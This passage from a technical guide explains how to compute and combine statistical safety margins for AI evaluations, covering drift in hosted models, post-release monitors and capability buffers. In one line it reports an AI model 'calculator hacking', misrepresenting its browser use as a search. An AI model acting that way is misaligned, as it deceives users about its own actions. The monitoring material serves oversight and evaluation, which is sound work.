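A developer making a safety claim also has to consider how the method computes the bound. The exact lower bound from the 90 passes in 100 expert marks alone is 83.6%, two points below the corrected bound. But the normal approximation on the same marks gives 85.1%, so most of the apparent gain comes from a less cautious formula rather than from the judge. With a judge of this quality, the developer should rely on the exact bound from the human labels. The correction is more useful when the judge is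 much better and can easily score thousands of outputs.

Arawjo's corrected tests kept false positives near 5% across a wide range of simulated biases. On the essays, Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random choices of 30 human labels per topic, and the corrected test reported a difference in 5% of them. These results depend on several conditions:

- The evaluator must choose the labelled items completely at random. If experts label only the clear or convenient cases, the judge will probably make fewer mistakes on those than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

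- Nobody may use the labelled items to improve the judge. Even adjusting its instructions after a glance at the disagreements makes the judge look better on those items than it is elsewhere.

- There must be enough labels. Arawjo's software reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 labels for each system or condition, and Arawjo recommends at least 30.

- The human labels must themselves be reliable, because the method corrects the judge only towards the human graders. If the experts miss the same errors as the judge, the result is still too high.

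If the judge matches the experts on all 30 labelled items, the correction and its estimated uncertainty are both zero, but by the zero-failure rule the judge could still be wrong on up to 9.5% of items. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one on which the judge is too generous and one on which it is too harsh. This gives the correction some uncertainty without changing its average. A developer making a safety claim can be more cautious and assume that the judge wrongly passes up to 9.5% of all answers, or have experts mark more items to lower that figure.

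Related items also make human labels less informative. If the 100 labelled answers concern only ten documents, the judge may have made all six generous errors on one of them, and the standard error of 0.027 would then be too small. Arawjo's software cannot yet combine the correction with repeated runs. For now, a developer with grouped items can pick whole documents at random, have experts mark every answer on them, and apply Gaffke's bound to the document averages.

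## When the system or its inputs change after the test

Suppose the medical summariser passes its test in March and a hospital relies on the result until December. By then, doctors may be sending different kinds of notes, and the company that hosts the underlying language model may have replaced it. The developer needs to allow for such changes, then monitor the system to check whether the allowance was large enough.

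### Four kinds of change

How much the old results are still worth depends on what has changed.

- The inputs may change, for example if the hospital starts sending scanned handwritten notes. If the system handles each type of note as well as before, the developer can reuse the old results by giving them new weights.

- The system may change. A provider can replace the model, or the developer can alter the scaffold, which is the software around the model, including its instructions, memory and tools. The old results then describe a different system, and the developer has to test again.

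- Users may adapt. Attackers search for requests that get past a safeguard and share the ones that work. The inputs then shift towards whatever the system handles worst, so a fixed set of test prompts understates the failure rate.

- People may get more out of the same model after the test by building better tools around it. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than the company puts into assessing the risk. This mainly affects claims that a model is not dangerously capable.

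### Measured changes in hosted models

Most developers reach a hosted model through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the provider. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 of these connections, called endpoints, for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible first words of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, although they tracked the average endpoint for less than three months in total.

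Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers replied to the researchers' questions but would not give details. The changes may have been harmless, because the method detects shifts in the probabilities and does not measure whether the answers got worse.

In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) repeatedly tested four GPT models over 18 months on the same task, predicting an electrical property of materials. Error differed from the model's average by up to 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned GPT model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. They attribute the GPT-4o figure to a change of endpoint in November 2024. Some of the smaller differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

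Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. If misrouted requests failed 20 percentage points more often than others, the overall failure rate would have risen by 0.16 points at first and by 3.2 points in that hour. A test of ordinary size could not detect the smaller rise, and Anthropic says its evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting. The harm was also uneven, because later requests from an affected user were likely to go to the wrong servers too.

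In spring 2026, Claude Code's scaffold changed while the model stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the coding tool to a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. The API was unaffected. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm from the instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop. If that meant a fall from 90% to 87%, a developer would need about 1,400 separate tests of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it.

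Other reports of drift are more striking but rest on less evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports running the same protocol on a fixed version of GPT-4o eight times in May and eight times in June. A measure of the model's influence as a judge averaged 1.176 in May and was zero in every June run. The paper infers an unannounced update, but nobody has confirmed one.

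Any such comparison needs a baseline for the ordinary variation between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which outputs from the same version differed between runs 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A developer should run the test twice on the same day before attributing a difference between months to drift.

### Reweighting old results to a new mix of inputs

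If only the mix of inputs has changed, and the developer knows the new mix, the old results can still support a claim. Suppose the developer tested the summariser on 100 notes and scored each summary as a pass or a fail:

| Type of note | Passes | Share of test | Share at new hospital | Weight per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 78 of 80 | 80% | 50% | 0.625 |
| Handwritten | 16 of 20 | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

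If the mix of inputs changes after the test, the test results can be reweighted by multiplying each result by its group's new share of inputs divided by its old share. In the test, the system passed 94% of the time, with an exact lower bound of 88.5%. If the inputs are now split evenly between a group with a 97.5% pass rate and a group with an 80% pass rate, the reweighted pass rate is 0.5 × 97.5% + 0.5 × 80%, or 88.75%, before any margin for chance.

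Reweighting also makes the result less precise, because it relies heavily on a few of the tests. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 156.25, so the 100 tests give about as much precision as 64 equally weighted tests. The handwritten results have the larger weights and also vary more, and allowing for that reduces the figure to about 48.

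A more cautious method needs no effective sample size. The developer computes a 97.5% exact lower bound for each type of note, so that the chance of either bound being too high is at most 5%, and then averages the bounds, weighted by the new shares. The bounds are 91.3% for typed notes and 56.3% for handwritten ones, so the overall bound is 73.8%. Testing 60 more handwritten notes would help most. If the system still passed 80% of them, the overall bound would rise to about 80%.

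The loss is much greater for types that were rare in the test. If 2 of the 100 test notes were speech transcripts but 30% of the new hospital's notes are, each of those two results gets a weight of 15 and the effective sample size falls to 20. A type missing from the test cannot get a weight.

Reweighting assumes that performance on each type of input stays the same. This assumption fails if the new hospital's handwriting is harder to read, because its handwritten notes then differ from the ones in the test. The developer can check by scoring a few dozen notes of each type from the new hospital. The assumption also fails when attackers adapt by choosing the requests within each type that the system handles badly.

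### Worst-case allowances when only the size of the change is known

Sometimes a developer cannot predict how the inputs will change but can justify a limit on how much they will change. The size of the change can be measured by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old distribution and its probability under the new one. If scores run from 0 to 1 and this distance is at most 0.05, the average score can fall by at most 0.05. It falls that far if 5% of the probability moves from inputs that score 1 to inputs that score 0. The summariser's lower bound of 0.718 from Gaffke's method would then become 0.668.

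Adaptive users can cause this worst case. Suppose a filter stops 98% of harmful requests in a test, and attackers then switch 10% of the traffic to requests they know will get through. The share that gets through rises from 2% to 11.8%. The total variation distance is 0.098, which is exactly the rise in the failure rate.

The chi-square distance often gives a smaller allowance. Let w be the probability of an input under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The chi-square distance d is the average of (w − 1)² over the old inputs. The change in the average score equals the average of (w − 1)(x − μ), where x is the score and μ is the old average. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average score therefore falls by at most

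√(d × variance of the old scores)

For the hospital with more handwritten notes, the total variation distance is 0.30 and d is 0.5625. The more the developer knows about the change, the smaller the allowance:

| What the developer knows | Possible fall in the pass rate |
|---|---|
| The new mix, and that performance on each type is unchanged | 5 points |
| The chi-square distance and the old variance | 18 points |
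| The total variation distance | 30 points |

The chi-square formula uses the variance of the whole population of scores, which a small sample can understate. For scores from 0 to 1, the developer can instead use L(1 − L) as the variance, where L is a lower bound of at least 0.5 on the old average. With L = 0.718 and d = 0.05, the allowance is 0.10, compared with 0.05 using the sample variance of the original 20 summaries. The chi-square distance is infinite if any previously impossible input becomes possible, so unlike total variation, it cannot cover entirely new types of input.

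Old test data cannot show how large a future change will be. Two systems with identical test results may be used in hospitals whose notes later change by very different amounts. Evidence for a limit on that change has to come from elsewhere, such as a contract that restricts the permitted inputs or software that rejects unfamiliar ones.

A record of past changes is weaker evidence. If the next quarter's change comes from the same process as the last four, it has a 20% chance of being larger than all of them. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer needs records from 19 past quarters, or nearly five years. Few AI products have been stable enough for that long, so the developer should label an allowance based on past drift as a judgement.

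### How far back to look

After release, the developer can collect new results and base the claim on recent ones. Using results from a longer period makes the estimate less noisy, because there are more of them, but the older ones may no longer apply.

Suppose experts mark 50 randomly chosen summaries a week, the system passes about 90% of the time, and its pass rate could fall by up to half a percentage point a week. If the last w weeks of results are pooled, the margin for chance is about 7.0/√w points, using the normal approximation. The results are on average (w − 1)/2 weeks old, so the current pass rate could be up to (w − 1)/4 points below the pooled average.

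| Window | Margin for chance | Allowance for stale results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.0 points | 0 | 7.0 points |
| 3 weeks | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 weeks | 2.6 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 13 weeks | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 25 weeks | 1.4 | 6.0 | 7.4 |

The best window here is about six weeks. If the pass rate could fall by at most a tenth of a point a week, the best window would be about 17 weeks. The weekly limit and the window belong in the plan with the developer's other advance choices.

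A limit on gradual change also gives no protection against a sudden update. If the pass rate drops by 14 points overnight, the average over a seven-week window falls by only two points after the first week. A developer who knows that the system has changed should discard the older results.

### How repeated looks break an ordinary bound

Monitoring means computing a bound repeatedly, and an ordinary 95% bound allows a 5% chance of error each time. If the developer computes a new bound each week from that week's results alone, the chance that at least one is wrong is up to 40% after ten weeks and 93% after a year.

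Pooling all the results so far reduces the problem but does not remove it. If evaluators calculate the bound at ten evenly spaced points as the sample grows, at least one of the ten is wrong about 17% of the time, even if the pass rate never changes. Anyone who stops testing as soon as the bound meets the requirement is taking advantage of these errors.

A confidence sequence solves this by giving a new bound after each result, with at most a 5% chance that any of the bounds is ever wrong. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build such sequences from the same imaginary bets that gave a bound for a fixed sample. Markov's inequality limits the gambler's chance of having 20 units of money at one chosen time to 5%. Ville's inequality is stronger and puts the same limit on the chance of ever having 20 units. The game remains fair if the gambler stops on first reaching 20, so the average outcome is still at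 most one unit. At most one gambler in 20 can therefore get that far.

For pass-or-fail results, a simple version tests each candidate pass rate m by starting with one unit of money spread evenly over all rates above m. The money on a rate θ is multiplied by θ/m after each pass and by (1 − θ)/(1 − m) after each failure. With 47 passes in 50 tests, the lower bound is about 80%, compared with 85.2% for the exact bound. The bound is about five points lower, but the developer can check the results after every test and stop at any time.

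As with the bet on a fixed sample, the guarantee depends on the expected value staying the same from one result to the next. If it does, the developer can keep the highest lower bound found so far, because all the bounds are probably correct at once. But if the pass rate falls, the developer will still be using a high bound from when the system performed better.

### Covering a running average that moves

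Some confidence sequences remain valid when performance changes, but they cover a different quantity, the running average of the true pass rates so far. The simplest one extends Hoeffding's bound. The developer chooses one stake λ in advance and uses it for every result. After t scores between 0 and 1 with an average of x̄, the lower bound on the running average is

x̄ − ln 20/(λt) − λ/8

This holds every time the developer checks the results, however the pass rate has changed. The developer can choose λ to give the smallest margin at a particular sample size. With λ = 0.155, the best choice for 1,000 results, the margin is 9.7 points after 250 results, 3.9 after 1,000 and 2.4 after 4,000. An ordinary Hoeffding bound, which allows only one check, has margins of 7.7, 3.9 and 1.9 points at the same sample sizes. Howard and colleagues published a version in 2021 that also uses the observed spread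 of the scores, so its margin is smaller when the scores vary little.

Betting sequences with changing stakes lack this property. A gambler who bets heavily in the good weeks and stops before the bad ones keeps the winnings, so the method can reject a candidate average that is correct for the whole period. Before using a confidence sequence to monitor a live system, the developer should check which quantity the sequence covers.

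A valid bound on the running average can still hide a recent drop in performance. If a system passes 95% of its first 1,000 cases and 75% of the next 250, its running average is still 91%. That average is useful for reviewing how patients have fared so far, but a doctor about to rely on the next summary needs to know about the 75%.

### Monitoring for harmful change

Many changes do no harm. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models, found that several responded faster later on than in their first week after launch. A monitor that raised an alarm at every change would raise so many that people would stop checking them.

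Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed tests that react only to harmful changes. The tests compute an upper bound on the model's average loss before release and a confidence sequence for its average loss after release. They raise an alarm when the sequence's lower bound exceeds the pre-release upper bound by more than a preset tolerance. The sequence is valid however often it is checked, so continuous monitoring does not increase the chance of a false alarm.

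A simplified monitor shows how long detection can take. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate of at most 15%, and the gambler bets that the rate is 25%. Each failure multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.25/0.15, or 1.67, and each success multiplies it by 0.75/0.85, or 0.88. The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 20. As long as the failure rate never exceeds 15%, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most 5%. The alarm takes about 90 results if the rate is 25% from the start, and about 30 if it is 35%.

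This monitor becomes very slow to raise an alarm if the system works well at first. After 1,000 results with a 6% failure rate, the gambler has almost no money left, so if the failure rate then rises to 25%, the alarm takes about 2,700 more results. The standard remedy, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is to restart the bet whenever the gambler's money drops below one unit.

With restarts, a monitor will eventually raise a false alarm, so the developer controls the average time between false alarms instead. Setting the alarm at 10,000 units guarantees an average of at least 10,000 results between false alarms. A rise in the failure rate to 25% then takes about 270 results to detect, and a rise to 35% takes about 95. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly finds that, for another method that looks backwards from the latest result,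 the expected delay shrinks as the increase in loss grows.

These monitors require a label for each output saying whether it was right, but experts may be able to label only a few. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies the correction for AI judges to this problem. It tests whether the running average loss has risen too far above its pre-release level, while controlling false alarms.

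*WATCH* (2025) addresses cases where the developer expects some change in the inputs. It starts from a conformal test, which ranks how unusual each new case is compared with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a gambler cannot profit by betting that high ranks will come up more often. *WATCH* weights the earlier cases to match the new inputs, much as in the hospital example, so that a moderate change in the mix of inputs does not trigger an alarm. The gambler profits, which triggers the alarm, if the relation between inputs and correct answers changes or the inputs move further than the weights can correct for.

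### Detecting a replaced model

A developer can also check for changes to a provider's model without marking any answers. Chauvin and colleagues compare the average probability of each possible first word in two batches of replies. They then shuffle the replies between the batches many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large. The method could detect a single step of further training in small models that they altered deliberately. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year for each endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a test with 100 algebra questions.

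Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on a large gateway service return these probabilities. Other methods use ordinary replies. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) sends a fixed set of prompts and accumulates evidence in a way that allows repeated checks. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also tests the hypothesis that the model has not changed, while trying to keep the cost of each check low.

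Such checks would have helped little with either of Anthropic's incidents. An hourly request would have hit the misrouting bug about once every five days when it affected 0.8% of traffic. The coding tool's faults were in its own software, so a check on the API would have missed them. A developer therefore has to test the complete product as well as the model inside it.

When a check finds a change, the developer should repeat the acceptance test before relying on the old claim. If the provider announces updates, the developer can run the test before switching. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update until it meets set standards for safety and performance. A gate cannot stop a silent update, because the new model is already answering users by the time anyone notices.

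### Buffers for capabilities that grow between tests

An alarm after release may come too late for a dangerous capability, so developers set a warning level below the dangerous one. Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets an alert threshold below each critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. It calls the gap between the two a safety buffer.

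Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if rapid progress makes the buffer too small. When a model reaches the threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the response may include updating the threshold. That may be reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the company change the threshold after seeing the result.

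The framework doesn't specify how large the buffer should be. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, describes the alert threshold as marginally below the critical level. Whether a small gap is enough depends on how fast capabilities grow and how often the company tests. Suppose the critical level is a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, success rates rise by up to five points a month, and assessments are six months apart. The true rate could rise by 30 points between assessments, so it must be no higher than 20% at one assessment to be sure of not exceeding 50% before the next.

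Sampling error lowers the threshold further. With 50 independent tasks, the 95% upper bound stays below 20% only if the model solves at most five. For a critical level of 50%, the alert would therefore have to trigger at six successes, a measured rate of 12%. Any allowance for better tools that outsiders may build would lower the threshold again. Google says it tries to include such tools in its own tests, which reduces the allowance needed, but someone may still find a better one.

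Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that capability thresholds need safety margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. Unless a company states how much risk it would accept, nobody outside it can work out how large the safety margin should be.

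That assessment predates the current version of Google's framework, published in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, calls it an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That objection applies to the buffer, and Google could answer much of it by publishing the rate of progress it assumes, the longest gap it allows between assessments, and its allowances for sampling error and better tools.

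## Combining the parts of the margin, checking it and stating the claim

Suppose a hospital will use the medical summariser only if at least 80% of its summaries are acceptable. The developer tests it on 50 notes, and 47 of the summaries are acceptable. The exact lower bound of 85.2% allows for chance in sampling. The developer then subtracts 3 points in case the notes change, which leaves 82.2%, and claims that at least 82% of summaries are acceptable.

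The 3 points need their own justification. Here, software at the hospital rejects kinds of notes that the test did not include, and the developer has good reason to think that at most 3% of accepted notes are of such kinds. Even if the summariser failed on all of them, its success rate would fall by at most 3 points, provided the mix of other notes stays the same.

| Part of the margin | Points | Basis |
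|---|---|---|
| Chance in sampling | 8.8 | Exact 95% lower bound for 47 of 50 |
| Related items | 0 | 50 different doctors, picked at random, wrote the notes |
| Grading errors | 0 | Two clinicians marked every summary |
| Changed inputs | 3.0 | Limit of 3% on untested kinds of note |
| Rounding down | 0.2 | Claim stated in whole points |
| Total | 12.0 | From 94% to 82% |

Any part of the margin set to zero also needs a reason. A reviewer who thinks both clinicians could overlook the same omission can replace the zero for grading with a number and check whether the claim still holds. It holds only narrowly now, because with one more failure in the test the bound would be 82.6%, and subtracting the 3-point allowance would leave 79.6%, below the requirement.

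### Sharing the 5% when an allowance comes from data

The lower bound already uses the whole 5% chance of error. That is fine if the 3% limit follows from the design of the software. But suppose the developer has to estimate the share of notes that are of untested kinds, and finds 3 among 300 randomly chosen notes at the hospital. The true share could be higher than 1%, so the allowance needs an upper bound, which can also be wrong.

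The chance that at least one of two bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, however the two are related. The developer can therefore divide the 5% between them:

| Error for the success rate | Error for the allowance | Lower bound | Allowance | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 85.2% | 2.6 points | 82.6%, with a total error of up to 10% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 83.5% | 2.9 points | 80.6% |
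| 4.5% | 0.5% | 84.9% | 3.6 points | 81.3% |

The uneven split gives a better claim than the even one. With only 50 tests, the lower bound on the success rate falls by 1.7 points when its share of the error drops from 5% to 2.5%, while the 300 notes give a fairly tight limit even with a share of 0.5%. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses the same split in a study of model rankings, setting aside 0.005 of a total of 0.05 in case an estimated input is wrong. The plan has to set the split before the test.

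### Making several claims at once

A developer who makes 20 claims, for example one for each medical specialty, can divide the permitted error in the same way. For a joint confidence of 95%, each claim gets an error of 0.25%. To show a failure rate of at most 5% with no failures, each specialty then needs 117 tests instead of the 59 needed for a single claim. The tests per claim only roughly double because their number is proportional to the logarithm of the permitted error.

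The division causes more difficulty when the test has already been run. At an error of 0.25%, a specialty that scored 47 out of 50 would have a lower bound of 78.2%, which misses the 80% requirement even without an allowance.

One alternative is to order the claims beforehand, test each at the full 5%, and stop at the first that fails. The developer can make a false claim only if the first false claim on the list passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance. This suits a developer who knows which specialties matter most, but an early failure blocks every later claim, even well-supported ones.

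The number of comparisons between systems grows faster than the number of claims about single systems. In Arawjo's example, eight models with five prompts each make 40 combinations and 780 pairs. Dividing 5% equally leaves about 0.006% for each pair. That is more cautious than necessary, because all the combinations answer the same questions and their results rise and fall together. For evaluations with at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure, which takes these relationships into account. For a few safety claims, equal division is simpler to check and needs no assumption about how the results are related.

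### Reporting the best of several versions

Suppose the developer tests ten versions of the summariser and reports only the best result. If all ten have a true success rate of 85%, each has a 4.6% chance of getting 47 or more acceptable summaries out of 50. If their results are independent, there is a 38% chance that at least one version does so. The developer would then claim a success rate of at least 85.2% for a version whose true rate is 85%. The bound accounts for luck in a single test but not for selecting the best of ten results.

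*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, let a few companies test several models privately and submit only the one they preferred. In its simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Yang and Chen write that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release. In the example above, testing 27 independent versions would give a 72% chance of a false claim.

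Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so choosing the best of them should inflate a result less than choosing among independent variants. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants can inflate a result as much as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely their scores are correlated. Outsiders know neither the number of variants nor the correlation, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand at each level of correlation. In one version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top model's lead withstands 13 to 17 at the correlations they consider, but not 27. Allowing for errors in the estimated inputs cuts the number to eight at one of those correlations. Even before accounting for selection, 391 of 394 leads on that leaderboard over the next-ranked model from another provider were too small to count as evidence that the higher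 model was better.

*Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) examines the same mistake in medicine, where researchers try several ways of building a risk index and report the best. Under a standard correction that ignores this selection, 95% intervals covered the true value 94% of the time with one candidate but only 70% with 100. A larger test does not necessarily solve the problem, because the bias from selecting the best candidate shrinks no faster than the standard error.

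A fresh test set does solve this problem. The developer uses the first 50 notes to choose a version, then tests only that version on 50 new ones. Because the choice was final before the new results existed, the ordinary bound applies to them without adjustment. The calculation must exclude the first 50 results. If the chosen version fails and the developer tries the runner-up on the same new notes, those notes become part of the selection too. A plan that permits two attempts should give each attempt half of the 5%.

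If the developer can't get new test items, they can correct the original results for having chosen among several versions. The simplest way is to divide the allowed error probability by the number of versions tried. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a less cautious correction that also applies to top-ranked models on leaderboards. Both corrections require a complete record of what the developer tried. A fresh test set is easier for an outsider to trust, because it gives a valid bound even if nobody counted the failed versions.

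### Choosing a method

The right bound depends on the results and on who would bear the cost of a wrong claim.

| Results | Who bears the cost of an error | Method | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, any number | Other people | Exact bound | Independent tests with the same pass rate | Failures cluster in a few documents or users |
| Pass or fail, 15 or more | The developer | Wilson | Its approximation suits the true rate | A small test with no failures |
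| Graded, known range, any number | Other people | Gaffke | Independent scores and a true limit on the range | A crash or a score outside the range |
| Graded, known range, 15 to 100 | The developer | Logit-t | Severe failures are absent or common enough to appear | Nearly identical scores |
| Graded, no limit on the side that matters | Either | Cap the scores, and bound the share above the cap | The cap was set in advance | Many results at the cap |
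| Worst cases matter, 59 or more for a 95/95 claim | Other people | Ordered scores | Independent scores | One crash determines the bound |
| Related items, few groups | Other people | Gaffke on group averages | Independent groups | Groups share a source, such as one hospital |
| Related items, hundreds of groups | The developer | Clustered standard error | The average is nearly normal | No errors, or one very large group |
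| AI judge with some human labels | Other people | Exact or Gaffke bound on the human labels | Labelled items picked at random | Experts marked only the easy cases |
| Results checked repeatedly | Either | Confidence sequence | Depends on the sequence: a constant rate, or a claim about the running average | Recent results differ from earlier ones |

Arawjo publishes similar decision trees for 15 to 100 items, and the evalstats software applies them automatically. They lead to Wilson and logit-t, the methods in the rows where the developer bears the consequences of an error.

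Several rows can apply at once. If an AI judge has graded ten summaries for each of 40 doctors, the developer can pick 20 of the doctors at random, have experts mark all their summaries and apply Gaffke's bound to the 20 averages.

### Checking the margin by simulation

A simulation can show whether the chosen method suits the test. The assessor invents a population with a known success rate, draws thousands of samples the same size as the real one, and computes the lower bound for each. The share of bounds above the known rate is the method's actual error rate.

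The population should be unfavourable but plausible. A useful starting point is a kind of failure that the real test could easily have missed. For example, a problem that affects 5.8% of notes has a 5% chance of not appearing in 50 independent tests, so the check should include a population with this problem even if the real scores look perfect.

The assessor may worry that some of the summariser's test notes are related. Suppose the 50 notes had come from ten doctors, five from each, and that the summariser fails on every note from 10% of all doctors and succeeds on 94% of notes from the rest. Its true success rate is then 84.6%. About 35% of samples include none of the difficult doctors, and most of those samples give at least 47 successes. As a result, the exact bound is above the true rate in about 23% of samples, compared with only 4% when the 50 notes come from different doctors. The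 simulation therefore supports the zero for related items in the developer's budget, but only because the notes came from different doctors.

The number of repetitions limits how precisely a simulation can measure the error. According to *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017), the standard error of an estimated coverage is at most half a percentage point with 10,000 repetitions. At 95% coverage, it is about 0.2 points. Of 87 published simulation studies that reported the number of repetitions, only four justified it.

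Assessors can also use real results instead of an invented population. Yang and Chen took 12 families of related public models, hid all but the winner and replayed the selection 100,000 times. Their method erred on the safe side in every family. They also tested it on 18 cases with models they had trained themselves, and it failed clearly in one, where the variants' scores varied more than the method assumed. Adding an allowance for unequal variation fixed that case. If a simulation fails, the assessor should likewise change the method or add an allowance, then run the check again.

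### Comparing past margins with what happened later

A simulation tests only the problems that somebody thought to include, but results after release can reveal others. No published study appears to have checked whether one-sided safety margins for AI systems held up in use. The closest work compares single-number forecasts with later outcomes.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each and had a new model write one instead. An AI grader counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model. They finalised the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its results, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

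Across three models and 60 forecasts, the predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To trace the sources of error, the researchers also repeated the forecast with conversations from GPT-5.4's own users, which removed any effect of changed inputs. Most of the largest errors remained, because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Changed inputs alone would have caused an error of at most about 2.5 times. A margin with a generous allowance for changed inputs but none for an unrealistic test environment would not have covered the main cause of the largest errors.

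Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, made similar forecasts from WildChat, the public collection of older conversations, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A developer with such a record could multiply each new forecast by 11, so that a forecast of 2 cases per 100,000 becomes a claim of at most 22. The record would not justify the same factor for AI agents, because the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work than for the rest.

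A developer can keep the same kind of record for margins, listing each claim's stated bound, every allowance and the rate later observed in a large random sample of real use. If the margins work as intended, at most about one claim in 20 should turn out false. Four or more false claims out of 20 would then be a clear warning, because that would happen only 1.6% of the time if the claims are independent. Even if none of the 20 turns out false, the zero-failure rule implies that up to 14% of such claims could still be false. It would take 59 claims without an error to show that at most 5% are false.

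### Allowances set by judgement

Some doubts have no data behind them at the time of the claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show one way to include them. Subjective logic represents a claim by three numbers that add up to 1, namely belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. From r successes and s failures,

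b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

In an example from Herd and colleagues, a vision system detects 2,334 traffic cones at roadworks and misses 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. With so many cones, the uncertainty is only 0.0008. They then use their judgement to increase it, for instance because the quality of the data set is unclear.

The three numbers correspond to a Beta distribution, which makes it possible to see what the added uncertainty does. If the assessor raises u and keeps the ratio of belief to disbelief the same, the claim changes as follows:

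| Uncertainty u | Equivalent number of cones | 95% lower credible bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 2,440 | 94.9% |
| 0.05 | 38 | 86% |
| 0.10 | 18 | 79% |

The method makes the doubt visible, but the choice between 0.05 and 0.10 changes the result by seven points, and few people could defend either number. Adding uncertainty also works like reducing the sample size, which poorly describes many faults in a data set. If the data set contains no cones at night, the results provide no evidence about night-time detection, however many daytime cones the assessor discounts.

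Herd and colleagues also update the opinion while the system is in use. Each stretch of ten video frames without a violation raises confidence a little, while a violation lowers it at once. They chose this rule because it responds quickly to danger, and they say that it deliberately departs from ordinary Bayesian updating. It can work well as an alarm, but the updated belief is not the probability that Bayesian updating would give from the same evidence.

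An allowance in percentage points is easier to question if it describes a specific event, such as 3% of notes being of untested kinds and the system failing on all of them. The developer can also report the largest allowance that would still let the claim meet the requirement, as Yang and Chen do with hidden variants. With 47 successes out of 50 and a requirement of 80%, that allowance is 5.2 points. A hospital that doubts the developer's allowance of 3 points then only has to decide whether performance could plausibly fall by more than 5.2 points.

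### When the caution adds up

Critics can fairly object that adding several cautious allowances to an already cautious bound leads to sound systems being rejected. The table shows how this affects a summariser with a true success rate of 90%, ten percentage points above the hospital's requirement. The last column uses the approximate planning formula given earlier.

| Total allowances | Successes needed in 50 | Chance of acceptance | Tests needed for an 80% chance |
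|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 62% | about 85 |
| 3 points | 47 | 25% | about 155 |
| 6 points | 48 | 11% | about 425 |

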